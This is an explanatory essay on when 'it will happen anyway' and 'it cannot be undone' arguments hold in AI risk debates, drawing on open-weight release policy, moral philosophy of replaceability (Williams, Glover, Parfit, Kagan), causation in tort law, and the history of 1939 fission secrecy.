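# When arguments from inevitability or irreversibility are sound in AI risk debates

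## What these arguments claim and what would make them sound

Disputes about AI risk are often about whether a particular step, such as publishing a model or training a stronger one, makes things worse. People use two kinds of argument to conclude that it does not. An *inevitability argument* is the claim that an outcome will happen anyway, so contributing to it or not resisting it does no harm. An *irreversibility argument* starts from the premise that something cannot be undone. Some people infer that further steps do no harm, and others that the first step needs special caution.

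A common irreversibility argument concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. When they are public, "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run" the model, as NVIDIA's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* puts it. Suppose a company wants to publish such a model and a critic objects that it could help somebody break into computer networks. The company replies that equivalent models are already public and can't be recalled, so one more changes nothing. The same reasoning appears in arguments against regulation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes the common view that safety controls on open models are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes.

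The usual inevitability argument is that a rival will build the technology anyway. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses it against stopping AI development in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Legislators reason similarly. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, industry witnesses often spoke of AI development as unavoidable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not think a proposed pause was going to happen.

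### Four premises and a subtraction

In each of these examples, someone argues from a claim about the world (the thing will happen, or has happened) to a claim about a choice (so this step does no harm). The second claim follows only if four premises hold, and people who make the argument seldom state them.

1. The outcome is fixed whatever the actor does.
2. The outcome will be the same in timing, size and kind.
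3. The actor's step does not change what others do.
4. Only the difference that the actor makes matters morally.

The quantity at stake is the step's marginal effect:

marginal effect = (expected harm if the actor takes the step) − (expected harm if the actor does not)

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The *counterfactual* is what would happen if the actor did not take the step. Saying that the step "costs nothing" means that expected harm is the same whether or not the actor takes it.

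Suppose a harm of 100 units has a 90% chance of occurring without the step and is certain with it. Expected harm is 100 units with the step and 0.9 × 100 = 90 without it, so the step adds 10. A critic who ignores the rivals would wrongly attribute all 100 units to the step, and a defender who treats the 90% chance as a certainty would wrongly attribute none. If the 100 units stand for a hundred thousand deaths, the defender has left out ten thousand expected deaths.

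Only the difference between the two probabilities matters here. If the harm has a 30% chance of happening with or without the step, the step adds no risk, although nobody would call the harm inevitable. And an outcome can be almost certain while one actor's step still does considerable harm. So people can debate at length whether a development is inevitable without addressing the actor's question, which is how much the step would change the probability of harm.

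When the gap is small, the reason is usually *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the actor did not. Replaceability depends heavily on how many others there are. Suppose that one published model of a certain kind is enough to produce the harm, and that each other developer has an independent 50% chance of publishing one. With one other developer, the harm has a 50% chance of happening without the actor, so the actor's publication raises its probability by 50 percentage points. With four others, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so the actor adds about 6 points. With ten others, the actor adds about 0.1 points. This is called *overdetermination*, which means that several causes are each enough to produce the harm, so removing any one of them changes little. An actor with ten such others has a good argument, provided that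 they decide independently.

Even when some harm is certain, a step can change its size, timing or form. If 100 units of harm will follow the step and 80 would have come without it, the step adds 20, and the inevitability of the 80 doesn't excuse the other 20. The step may also bring the harm sooner, which matters when people would have used the extra time to prepare. Or it may change the form the harm takes. A model that runs only on its maker's servers and a downloadable model with the same abilities may have similar test scores, but only the server model's maker can watch what users do and cut them off. Amodei's own phrase, "nearly as fast", implies a difference in timing, though that difference could matter very little.

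People who estimate a marginal effect also tend to assume that nobody else will change their behavior in response. If a rival sees the earlier step, which had an expected loss of 10 units, and becomes more likely to take a gamble of its own (60% instead of 50%) with another 100 units at stake, the step's expected loss rises to 20 units. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) also influence competitors. They say that those who think AGI is coming feel pressure to build it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Amodei similarly describes the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling.

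A careful developer's participation could instead reduce harm overall, if its example makes rivals more careful. This is a serious argument for taking part, but it assumes that participation makes a difference, so a developer who relies on it cannot also claim that its participation changes nothing.

The moral premise is different because no measurement could settle it. Many people think it is wrong to take part in certain things even if those things would have happened anyway.

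In practice, a weaker claim than the one stated is often enough for the argument to succeed. A company that expects 15 units of benefit from a release has a reason to go ahead if the release would add 10 units of harm, but not if it would add 100. Showing that rivals would probably do the same thing, and so lowering the estimate from 100 to 10, would settle the decision even though the claim that the release adds no harm is false. Many inevitability arguments are best read as overstated versions of the claim that an action adds less harm than people think. Whether they are sound then depends on the size of the harm and the benefit.

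### From "eventually" to "soon"

An argument from inevitability can go wrong by leaving out the date. In *On Inevitability*, a blog essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), Borretti (2026) points out that "inevitable" covers the whole future, and that almost anything will happen over a long enough span. Even human extinction is inevitable, if only because of thermodynamics. Someone can therefore defend the modest claim that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years, then conclude that we should build superintelligent AI now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that a person who will die someday might as well die today.

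His solution is to add a time limit, calling an outcome "n-inevitable" if it is inevitable within n years. A person then has to say "AGI is 5-inevitable" and defend the five. This is useful because claims that something will happen eventually rest on different evidence from claims that it will happen within a set time. Evidence from physics and evolution may show that machines can in principle outdo brains, but it doesn't show whether a given company's decision this year changes the date.

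Both kinds appear in Amodei's essay. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or even from the control of fire. The transistor dates from 1947, so that kind of inevitability has already left room for more than 75 years of variation. His case against stopping rests entirely on the other claim, that competitors would follow closely. He also treats the timing as changeable, since he proposes denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to slow them by a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. His position that the arrival is settled but the date is open is consistent, but it does not support the conclusion that restraint is worthless.

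Borretti goes further and denies that superintelligence is inevitable on any short timescale. By his count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly and hiring from the same small pool of people. He doubts that something so centralized can be inevitable, and contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted and even North Korea built. In terms of the sum above, he is saying that the crowd is small, so each member's choice has a larger effect.

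His count is open to dispute (Google DeepMind trains frontier models too), and the number of leaders matters less if followers are close behind. The *lead time* is how long it takes, after one developer reaches a capability, for others to reach it or for it to become freely available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a lead time of 6 to 12 months for open-weight models, citing research from 2024 and 2025. If the leaders carry on, "somebody else will have this within the year" is therefore a reasonable forecast for many capabilities. But followers learn from what leaders publish and sell, and nobody knows how fast they would move if the leaders stopped.

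The same uncertainty applies to rival states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if other actors, such as China, are not planning to build AGI rapidly, there is no urgent need to race. Borretti thinks that China's leaders can see the danger as well as anyone and that cooperation is in both sides' interest. Amodei sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop without a means of enforcement. The two disagree about whether a government would hold back if others did, and facts about transistors or thermodynamics don't help answer that question.

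### The lazy argument

Cicero gives a full statement of this pattern of reasoning in *De Fato* (On Fate, 44 BC; Latin and English text at the Logic Museum). The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call one. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing. Cicero adds that the argument runs the same way with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover" in place of "you are fated to recover", and a confident forecast could fill the same role.

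Cicero reports a reply from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. Chrysippus believed in fate, so he could not answer the argument by denying it. Instead, he divided events into two classes. Some are simple. If Socrates is to die on a certain day, he will die on that day whatever he does. Others are complex, or "condestinate" in the translator's word, meaning fated only together with the actions that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Recovery from illness is also complex, because calling the doctor may be as much a part of what is fated as getting better.

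The fault lies in the words "whether or not", because a claim that something will happen doesn't establish what would happen if somebody acted differently. A forecast that open models with some dangerous ability will be public within a year may depend on the large developers continuing to publish. In that case, a large developer cannot cite the forecast to show that its own publishing makes no difference, because the forecaster assumed that it would publish. Similarly, Senator Blumenthal may well have been right that no pause was coming, but he was predicting the conduct of a legislature in which he had a vote and a platform, and such a prediction becomes more likely to come true with every legislator who accepts it.

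*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI company leaders, makes a related criticism of their prose. The essays present AGI as where history was already heading, and they tend to describe a success as something that simply "worked", without mentioning that people had gambled on it and brought it about. It is fair to criticize such writing for hiding choices. But this doesn't show that different choices would have changed the outcome much, since a sentence can leave out the people who acted and still be true about the outcome.

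Chrysippus's reply also has a limit, because it defeats the inference from certainty but not the inference from replaceability. Milo needs an opponent, but if twenty wrestlers have come to Olympia, any one of them can withdraw and the match will still take place. An actor who is that easy to replace can accept everything Chrysippus said and still maintain that their own contribution changes nothing.

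### What is done and what is still to come

Irreversibility arguments rest on a sound principle, that a past loss should not affect a choice if no available option can recover it. Economists call such losses *sunk costs*. Let L be the harm that has already happened, F₁ the future harm if the actor takes the step, and F₀ the future harm if not. The marginal effect of the step is (L + F₁) − (L + F₀) = F₁ − F₀, so L drops out however large it is. Somebody who opposes a new release only because earlier releases did so much damage has therefore made an error, and "what is done is done" is the right reply.

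The opposite error is to put future harm into L. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can reverse the publication, but most of the harm that people might do with the model is still in the future, as is any harm from the next model. Similarly, a leaked password is still worth changing even though nobody can undo the leak.

In the Logic Museum's text, Cicero reports the logician Diodorus's view that future events can no more be changed than past ones, and that this is merely easier to see in the past. Cicero answered that people who say a true prediction cannot become false are only explaining what the words mean. They have not shown that anything compels the event. The statement "if the harm will occur, then it will occur" is equally true of harms that people will cause by deciding it is too late to prevent them.

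Even when a release cannot be undone, its consequences can still be changed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, gives an example from outside AI. Smartphones came to seem a fact of life, but as evidence of harm to teenagers accumulated, school districts across the United States began to ban them. Smartphones still exist, but the bans changed how much of the school day children spent on them, and so the size of the harm. Eisikovits also advises paying attention to who calls a technology inevitable, since companies that sell AI profit from the belief. That is a good reason to check the claim, though it may still be true.

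Irreversibility can also be a reason for caution. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open-weight release as one-directional, since a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once released. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which supports openness, also concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw if dangerous capabilities come to light only after release. Waiting therefore has an *option value*, because the developer can still choose whether to release once it knows more.

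A person can argue from irreversibility both for care before a model is released and for indifference to its copies afterwards. But if a new model can do something that no public model could do before, its release is the first release of that capability, and the reasons for caution apply to that capability in full, however many weaker models are already public.

### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the baseline

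*Marginal risk* is the risk that a step adds compared with a stated *baseline*, the state of the world against which one measures. *Absolute risk* is the total risk that a system poses, whatever others do. As an invented example, suppose attackers could do 10 units of harm a year with a new model, 9 with competitors' current models, and 2 with no modern AI at all. The new model's absolute risk is 10, while its marginal risk is 1 against the competitors' models and 8 against a world without modern AI. A developer who reports "low marginal risk" without naming the baseline therefore tells the reader very little. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers use different baselines.

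The case for looking at marginal risk is still strong. Tse and colleagues focus largely on the dangers of open release, but they accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Blocking such a model would prevent almost no harm and would give up the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny and cheaper research.

Problems start when each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the next developer measures its model against the 10 units of harm now possible and adds 1, and the one after that measures against 11. After ten such releases, attackers can do 20 units of harm a year, even though no release added more than 1 and every developer may have done its subtraction correctly. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the boiling frog, and Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable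 on its own.

A baseline can also differ from the counterfactual. "Competitors' current models" describes what exists on the day of release, whereas the counterfactual is a forecast of what would happen without the release. If a rival will publish an equal model next month, this baseline overstates the effect of the release. It understates the effect of an open release if the competitors' models run on company servers, because their makers could tighten the safeguards or withdraw them.

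"Equivalent models are already public" is an empirical claim, and testing it takes more than comparing two models as released. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced person could get from it through further training (fine-tuning), since anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public. They also note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the counterfactual risk of open-weight models relative to closed ones as still unclear. A developer's claim that its model adds no risk will therefore often be untested.

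The right measure depends on who is deciding. A company deciding on one release has little control over its competitors' models, so marginal risk is the natural measure for its decision. A legislature can change the baseline by writing one rule for every developer in its jurisdiction. If it judges each release only by its marginal risk, it will miss most of what such a rule could prevent.

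## "If I don't, someone else will": the chemist and the weapons job

The best-known thought experiment about replaceability concerns George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. His health is poor, and he can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that a refusal won't make the job or the laboratory go away. The post would certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

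In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and Bernard Williams, who invented the example of George, attacks it.

Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should accept the job, because the weapons research would then go more slowly and his family would be better off than if he refused. The older chemist's argument is stronger than "it makes no difference", because he thinks George's presence would reduce the harm.

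Williams does not dispute these facts. He rejects two further reasons a utilitarian might give for George to refuse the job. The first is the guilt George would feel, but if taking the job is right, a utilitarian has to regard that guilt as irrational and can't give it much weight. The second is the example George would set, but he is too obscure to influence others. Williams also remarks that people accept far-fetched side effects only when these support the respectable answer.

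Williams objects to the moral premise that only the difference an actor makes matters. On a utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. George's decision then depends on his rival's character. If the rival had been lazy, the calculation might have favored refusing the job. Yet George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, and Williams finds it absurd to expect him to set that aside because another person's plans have changed the calculation. He calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's convictions and his actions. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong.

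Williams accepts that consequences can decide such cases. In his companion example, a traveler named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. So George may refuse the job even though somebody else will do the work, but Jim probably may not refuse the captain's offer. Williams gives no rule for how large the difference in outcomes must be to override a conviction, and he says that considerations of integrity do not resolve such dilemmas by themselves.

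### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover, who thinks people should judge acts by their consequences, examined the older chemist's argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover 2003). He begins by pointing out that it would also excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber at Belsen, since somebody else will always be willing to do it. Hardly anyone accepts the excuse in those cases, but people who care only about consequences find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

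Glover first deals with a weaker claim, that one person's act makes too little difference to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they plan another raid but have moral qualms. Then they realize that each plate holds 100 beans, and that the pleasure of eating one bean is too small for anyone to notice. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, but each bandit can now say he did no one noticeable harm.

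Glover's answer is the *principle of divisibility*. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If a hundred bandits each take a hundredth of a villager's lunch, each does a hundredth of the harm of taking it all. A bandit who does this to a hundred villagers does as much harm as if he had taken one villager's whole lunch.

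The principle applies only to harms that add up. Running an electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen the community's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices the difference, but every heater makes the blackout longer. Glover says such harms have a *discrimination threshold*, a size below which people can't detect them. An election has an *absolute threshold*, a sharp boundary between two outcomes. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and further votes don't change the result. A voter who knows the margin will be large therefore can't appeal to divisibility as a reason to vote.

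The principle doesn't help George either. Suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home. The villagers will then lose 10,000 beans whatever any one bandit does. Saying that every little counts answers the argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't answer "someone else will do it."

Glover answers the replacement argument mainly by pointing to side effects, so he is disputing the older chemist's facts. A scientist who turns down weapons work may find something more useful to research, while the rival applicants probably aren't choosing their work for its usefulness. Accepting the job would make the field a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle would make it a little less so and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job to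 slow the research down would also be difficult in practice, because the scientist would have to do just enough to avoid dismissal and hide his reasons every day. Glover doubts that people can confine that much deceit to one part of their lives.

Glover emphasizes spirals, in which the number of people who do something influences how many others do it. When people sell a currency, for instance, confidence in it falls and more people sell. One chemist's refusal could similarly make the next refusal easier. Nobody can predict where such a spiral would start, but the possibility gives the chemist some reason to refuse.

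Williams is right that people appeal to side effects too readily. Still, the adviser in his example is more certain about George's rival than real advisers usually are, and an actual applicant would do well to check every side effect on Glover's list. Glover concedes that these won't always be enough to justify refusing. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects may favor taking the job.

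Glover judges that case by its consequences. He calls the opposing view the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after a line that Alexander Solzhenitsyn quoted in his Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover objects that other people would be harmed so that the scientist could keep his hands clean. He adds that we can admire someone who refuses and still think that he decided wrongly. Williams had already argued that when a person recoils from such work, the feeling expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so he isn't refusing to protect himself from an unpleasant feeling. That answers the charge of squeamishness, but if the zealous rival's weapons kill more people, those deaths still count against George's refusal.

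People also appeal to fairness. If six people can push a car uphill and eight offer to help, it seems unfair for one of them to sit inside. Glover accepts this for the car, since the others must push harder, but not for voting, where one person staying home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, points out that he has assumed what is in dispute. People who care about fairness think that failing to do one's part is bad even when it burdens nobody. Like Williams, they object to the premise that all that matters is the difference an act makes.

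### Two shooters and one victim

The first mistake in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is to ignore replaceability. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and only you can save ten other people elsewhere. If all five of you stand on the platform and each counts an equal share of the lives saved, each saves twenty. That is more than ten, so you would join the others, and ten people would die needlessly. You should go elsewhere, because the miners will live anyway. Anyone who agrees can't reject the argument that "somebody else will do it" merely because people often use it as an excuse.

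Derek Parfit then turns to a case of overdetermination. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Someone who looks only at the effects of each act would have to conclude that neither X nor Y did anything wrong, since the man would have died anyway. Parfit calls this absurd. He proposes that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, as the two shots do when they kill the man.

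This principle needs a limit on who belongs to the group. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did nothing to him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y.

The limit also explains when someone may act on the assumption that a harm is already certain. Suppose X has given a man poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a second person's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. The smallest group here is X alone, because the man would have lived if X had not poisoned him. Y adds nothing to the harm and saves the second person's life.

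Parfit's 1984 principle challenges the premise that only the difference made by one's own act matters, but it fits the shooters better than it fits George. Both shooters fired, whereas the zealous rival never works in the laboratory if George takes the post, so he has done nothing for George's act to combine with. George's future colleagues are better candidates for a group that does harm with him, since the laboratory's chemists make the weapons together. But if other willing chemists would have replaced the whole staff, the harm would have happened even if they had all refused. The smallest group whose refusal would have prevented the harm would then have to include people who have never made a weapon.

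Four years later, in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdraws the appeal to what a group does together, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thinks that the effects of single acts are enough, provided that we separate what would be right given all the facts from what is right given what a person has reason to believe. If X and Y shoot by coincidence, each has every reason to believe that he is killing a man who would otherwise live, so each deserves blame. If they planned it together, each made a difference earlier, when his agreement to fire made the other's shot more likely.

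Suppose instead that they didn't plan it, but each expects the other to shoot. Parfit says each should hold fire if they would lose nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that the other will too, since holding fire can't make things worse and might save a life. If there is no such chance, Parfit looks to the shooters' motives to decide whether they deserve blame.

The 1988 argument turns most of the dispute back into one about facts. It also gives less support to someone in George's position, because a shooter loses nothing by holding fire, while George's refusal would leave his children worse off. Parfit recognizes that when acting differently requires a sacrifice, a person who does it alone can make the outcome slightly worse. A small chance that the rival would also refuse is then no longer enough by itself, and George has to weigh it against the harm to his children.

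### A small chance of a large difference

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) also tries to solve the problem without giving up the premise that an act should be judged only by the difference it makes. His example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a supermarket. Farms keep chickens in miserable conditions because millions of people buy them, but one purchase seems to have no effect on how many chickens the supermarket orders. Kagan argues against assigning each shopper a share of the total suffering, because belonging to a group that does harm together doesn't show that one's own act had any effect.

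His solution is to multiply. Suppose that the shop orders chickens in batches, so that every hundredth sale triggers an order for another hundred. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the next one:

expected effect = (1/100) × 100 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the batch doesn't affect the expected harm. If the shop orders chickens in batches of a thousand instead of a hundred, a purchase is ten times less likely to trigger an extra order, but that order is ten times larger. So the purchase almost certainly changes nothing, yet its expected harm is the same as if the shop had ordered one more chicken for that customer.

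Other philosophers had used the same reasoning. Alastair Norcross supposed that American farms respond only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breed 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who completes the group, so the expected saving is 25 birds a year, as many as the average chicken eater consumes. Parfit similarly argued that nuclear engineers may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but certainly not the same chance of killing a million people.

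The outcome may not be fixed, because George's laboratory might abandon a project after ten suitable chemists had turned it down. If George has a 1 in 10 chance of being the tenth to refuse, refusing will probably achieve nothing, but in expectation it prevents a tenth of a project.

Budolfson (2018) shows where the multiplication can go wrong in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts at the start of every month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and sells the rest to a neighbor, who burns them for heat. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so one purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the sale that crosses it to add one shirt in expectation. But a customer who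 knows Richard's sales history knows that the chance is far smaller. If it were one in ten million, the expected effect would be 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0005 of a shirt.

So the average effect of many acts is a good estimate of one act's expected effect only if the person has no idea how close the threshold is. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain enough waste to resemble Richard's business. Alastair Norcross has replied that such objections fail, partly because a significantly different calculation could still justify the same behavior. He has a point, since a tenth of a chicken's suffering might still outweigh the pleasure of a meal. But we would then have to study supply chains to know how far the estimate falls, and Kagan had hoped to avoid that.

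Budolfson also points out an unwelcome consequence of judging people only by the difference they make. Farmers could deliberately produce so much surplus that no single customer's purchase made a difference. Each purchase would then count as harmless, even though more animals suffered. A weapons laboratory could make each chemist's work count as harmless in the same way, by keeping a long waiting list of willing replacements.

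Julia Nefsky raises a different objection. She writes about "collective impact", meaning situations where the outcome depends on whether enough people act (Nefsky 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*). In a 2011 reply to Kagan, she denied that every such situation has a trigger. If many factories each add one speck of soot to the sky, a sky with a million specks looks different from one with none, but it doesn't follow that some particular speck made the view worse, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Without a trigger, we can't calculate an act's expected harm by multiplying a large effect by the small chance of causing it. Nefsky also argued that even when there is a trigger, the expected harm may not exceed the expected benefit.

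She proposes dropping the assumption that helping requires making a difference. On her view, a person can help to bring about an outcome, and have a reason to do so or to refrain, even if the outcome would have been the same without them. This challenges the moral premise while keeping what was attractive in Parfit's original principle. It doesn't establish how strong George's reason is compared with his children's needs.

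### Who takes the job instead

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, applied replaceability to real careers in a 2014 paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that a person may do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The charity could have hired somebody nearly as good, but whoever else took the well-paid job would probably not have donated as much. By the same reasoning, a banker has less harm to count against the donations, because another banker would have done most of it anyway.

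80,000 Hours later decided that replaceability matters less than it had suggested, as its other co-founder, Benjamin Todd, wrote in 2015. One reason is that employers don't fill every post that a candidate turns down. Another is that the person who would otherwise have taken the job goes on to do something else.

These complications can change the answer for George. Suppose the zealous rival would do 10 units of harm in the post and George would do 6. If the rival is certain to take the post if George declines, George prevents 4 units of harm by accepting. But if there is a 50% chance that the post would stay empty, the expected harm without George is 5 units, and he adds 1 by accepting.

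Now suppose that the rival is certain to take the post if George refuses, and that if George accepts, the rival joins a second weapons laboratory that would otherwise have been short of a chemist. If the rival does 4 units of harm there, the total is 10 whether or not George accepts. If the rival does 6, George's acceptance makes things worse. The older chemist overlooked this second vacancy. In general, one more person willing to do a kind of work makes it easier for employers to hire, so the workforce grows by between zero and one person.

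It also matters how well the replacement would do the job. Employers usually offer a job first to the candidate they expect to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the first choice will often do more harm than the runner-up. The argument that "someone else will do it" leaves out this difference. George's case is unusual because the man arranging the job hopes George will be bad at it.

MacAskill and Todd have since advised that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even when the overall benefits seem greater. They raise both kinds of objection, arguing that people who make such calculations may have the facts wrong and may also be wrong to think that morality is only about adding up consequences.

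### When courts set the question aside

Judges do a similar subtraction when they decide whether a defendant caused an injury. They usually ask whether the injury would have happened *but for* the defendant's wrongful act, and if it would have, the claim normally fails. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman went to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent him away without examining him. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the hospital negligent but not liable, because the man would have died even with proper treatment.

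The test gives the wrong answer for Parfit's two shooters, since each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit's 1988 draft quotes the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also ask which conditions were sufficient. American courts faced the same problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway's fire may have merged with another before burning the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have caused it.

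The asbestos cases are different because the difficulty there was proof. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after more than one employer had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. A worker with one negligent employer could win, but a worker with two could not show that either had probably caused his illness, so each employer could escape liability because the other had also been negligent. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, thought this unjust and allowed the claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk. The judges were deciding who should bear the loss when nobody could find out who had made the difference, without denying that it matters.

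The Lords considered an argument much closer to "someone else would have done it" in *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways*, also in 2002. Iraq had seized Kuwaiti aircraft during its 1990 invasion and handed them to its national airline. The airline argued that Kuwait Airways would have lost the planes anyway, because the Iraqi government would have kept them. The Lords rejected this, holding that anyone who wrongfully keeps another's property is liable to the owner, even if a different wrongdoer would have kept it instead. This rule is a legal counterpart of the moral objection to the older chemist, though it applies to a particular kind of wrong.

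Courts also had to decide how much each asbestos employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords ruled that each was liable only for its share of the risk, so a worker lost part of his compensation if a former employer had gone out of business without insurance. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a worker can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible employers, which can then seek contributions from the others.

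## Atomic research, 1939 to 1945

Unlike George's adviser, who knew what the rival chemist would do, the physicists who studied uranium in 1939 could only guess at their rivals' plans, and several of their guesses were wrong. We can now compare those guesses with what the rivals were doing, because historians have studied telegrams, laboratory reports and intelligence files from several countries.

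In December 1938 chemists in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a *chain reaction*, which might drive a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought of neutron chain reactions in 1933 and had feared the consequences ever since. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists weren't interested. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering then.

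Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Szilard could no longer have kept his idea secret, but nobody yet knew whether it would work. That depended on how many neutrons a fission releases, which few laboratories could measure.

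### Why Joliot published

On February 2, 1939, Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Joliot in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, raised the possibility of withholding results, and said he would cable if physicists in America agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi, who worked at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not mention that anyone wanted secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

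Physicists at Columbia had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller had persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review* hold back the Columbia papers, although Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality. When the French paper appeared, Fermi said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial fact, the number of neutrons per fission. Fermi was treating the whole secret as lost because part of it had been published.

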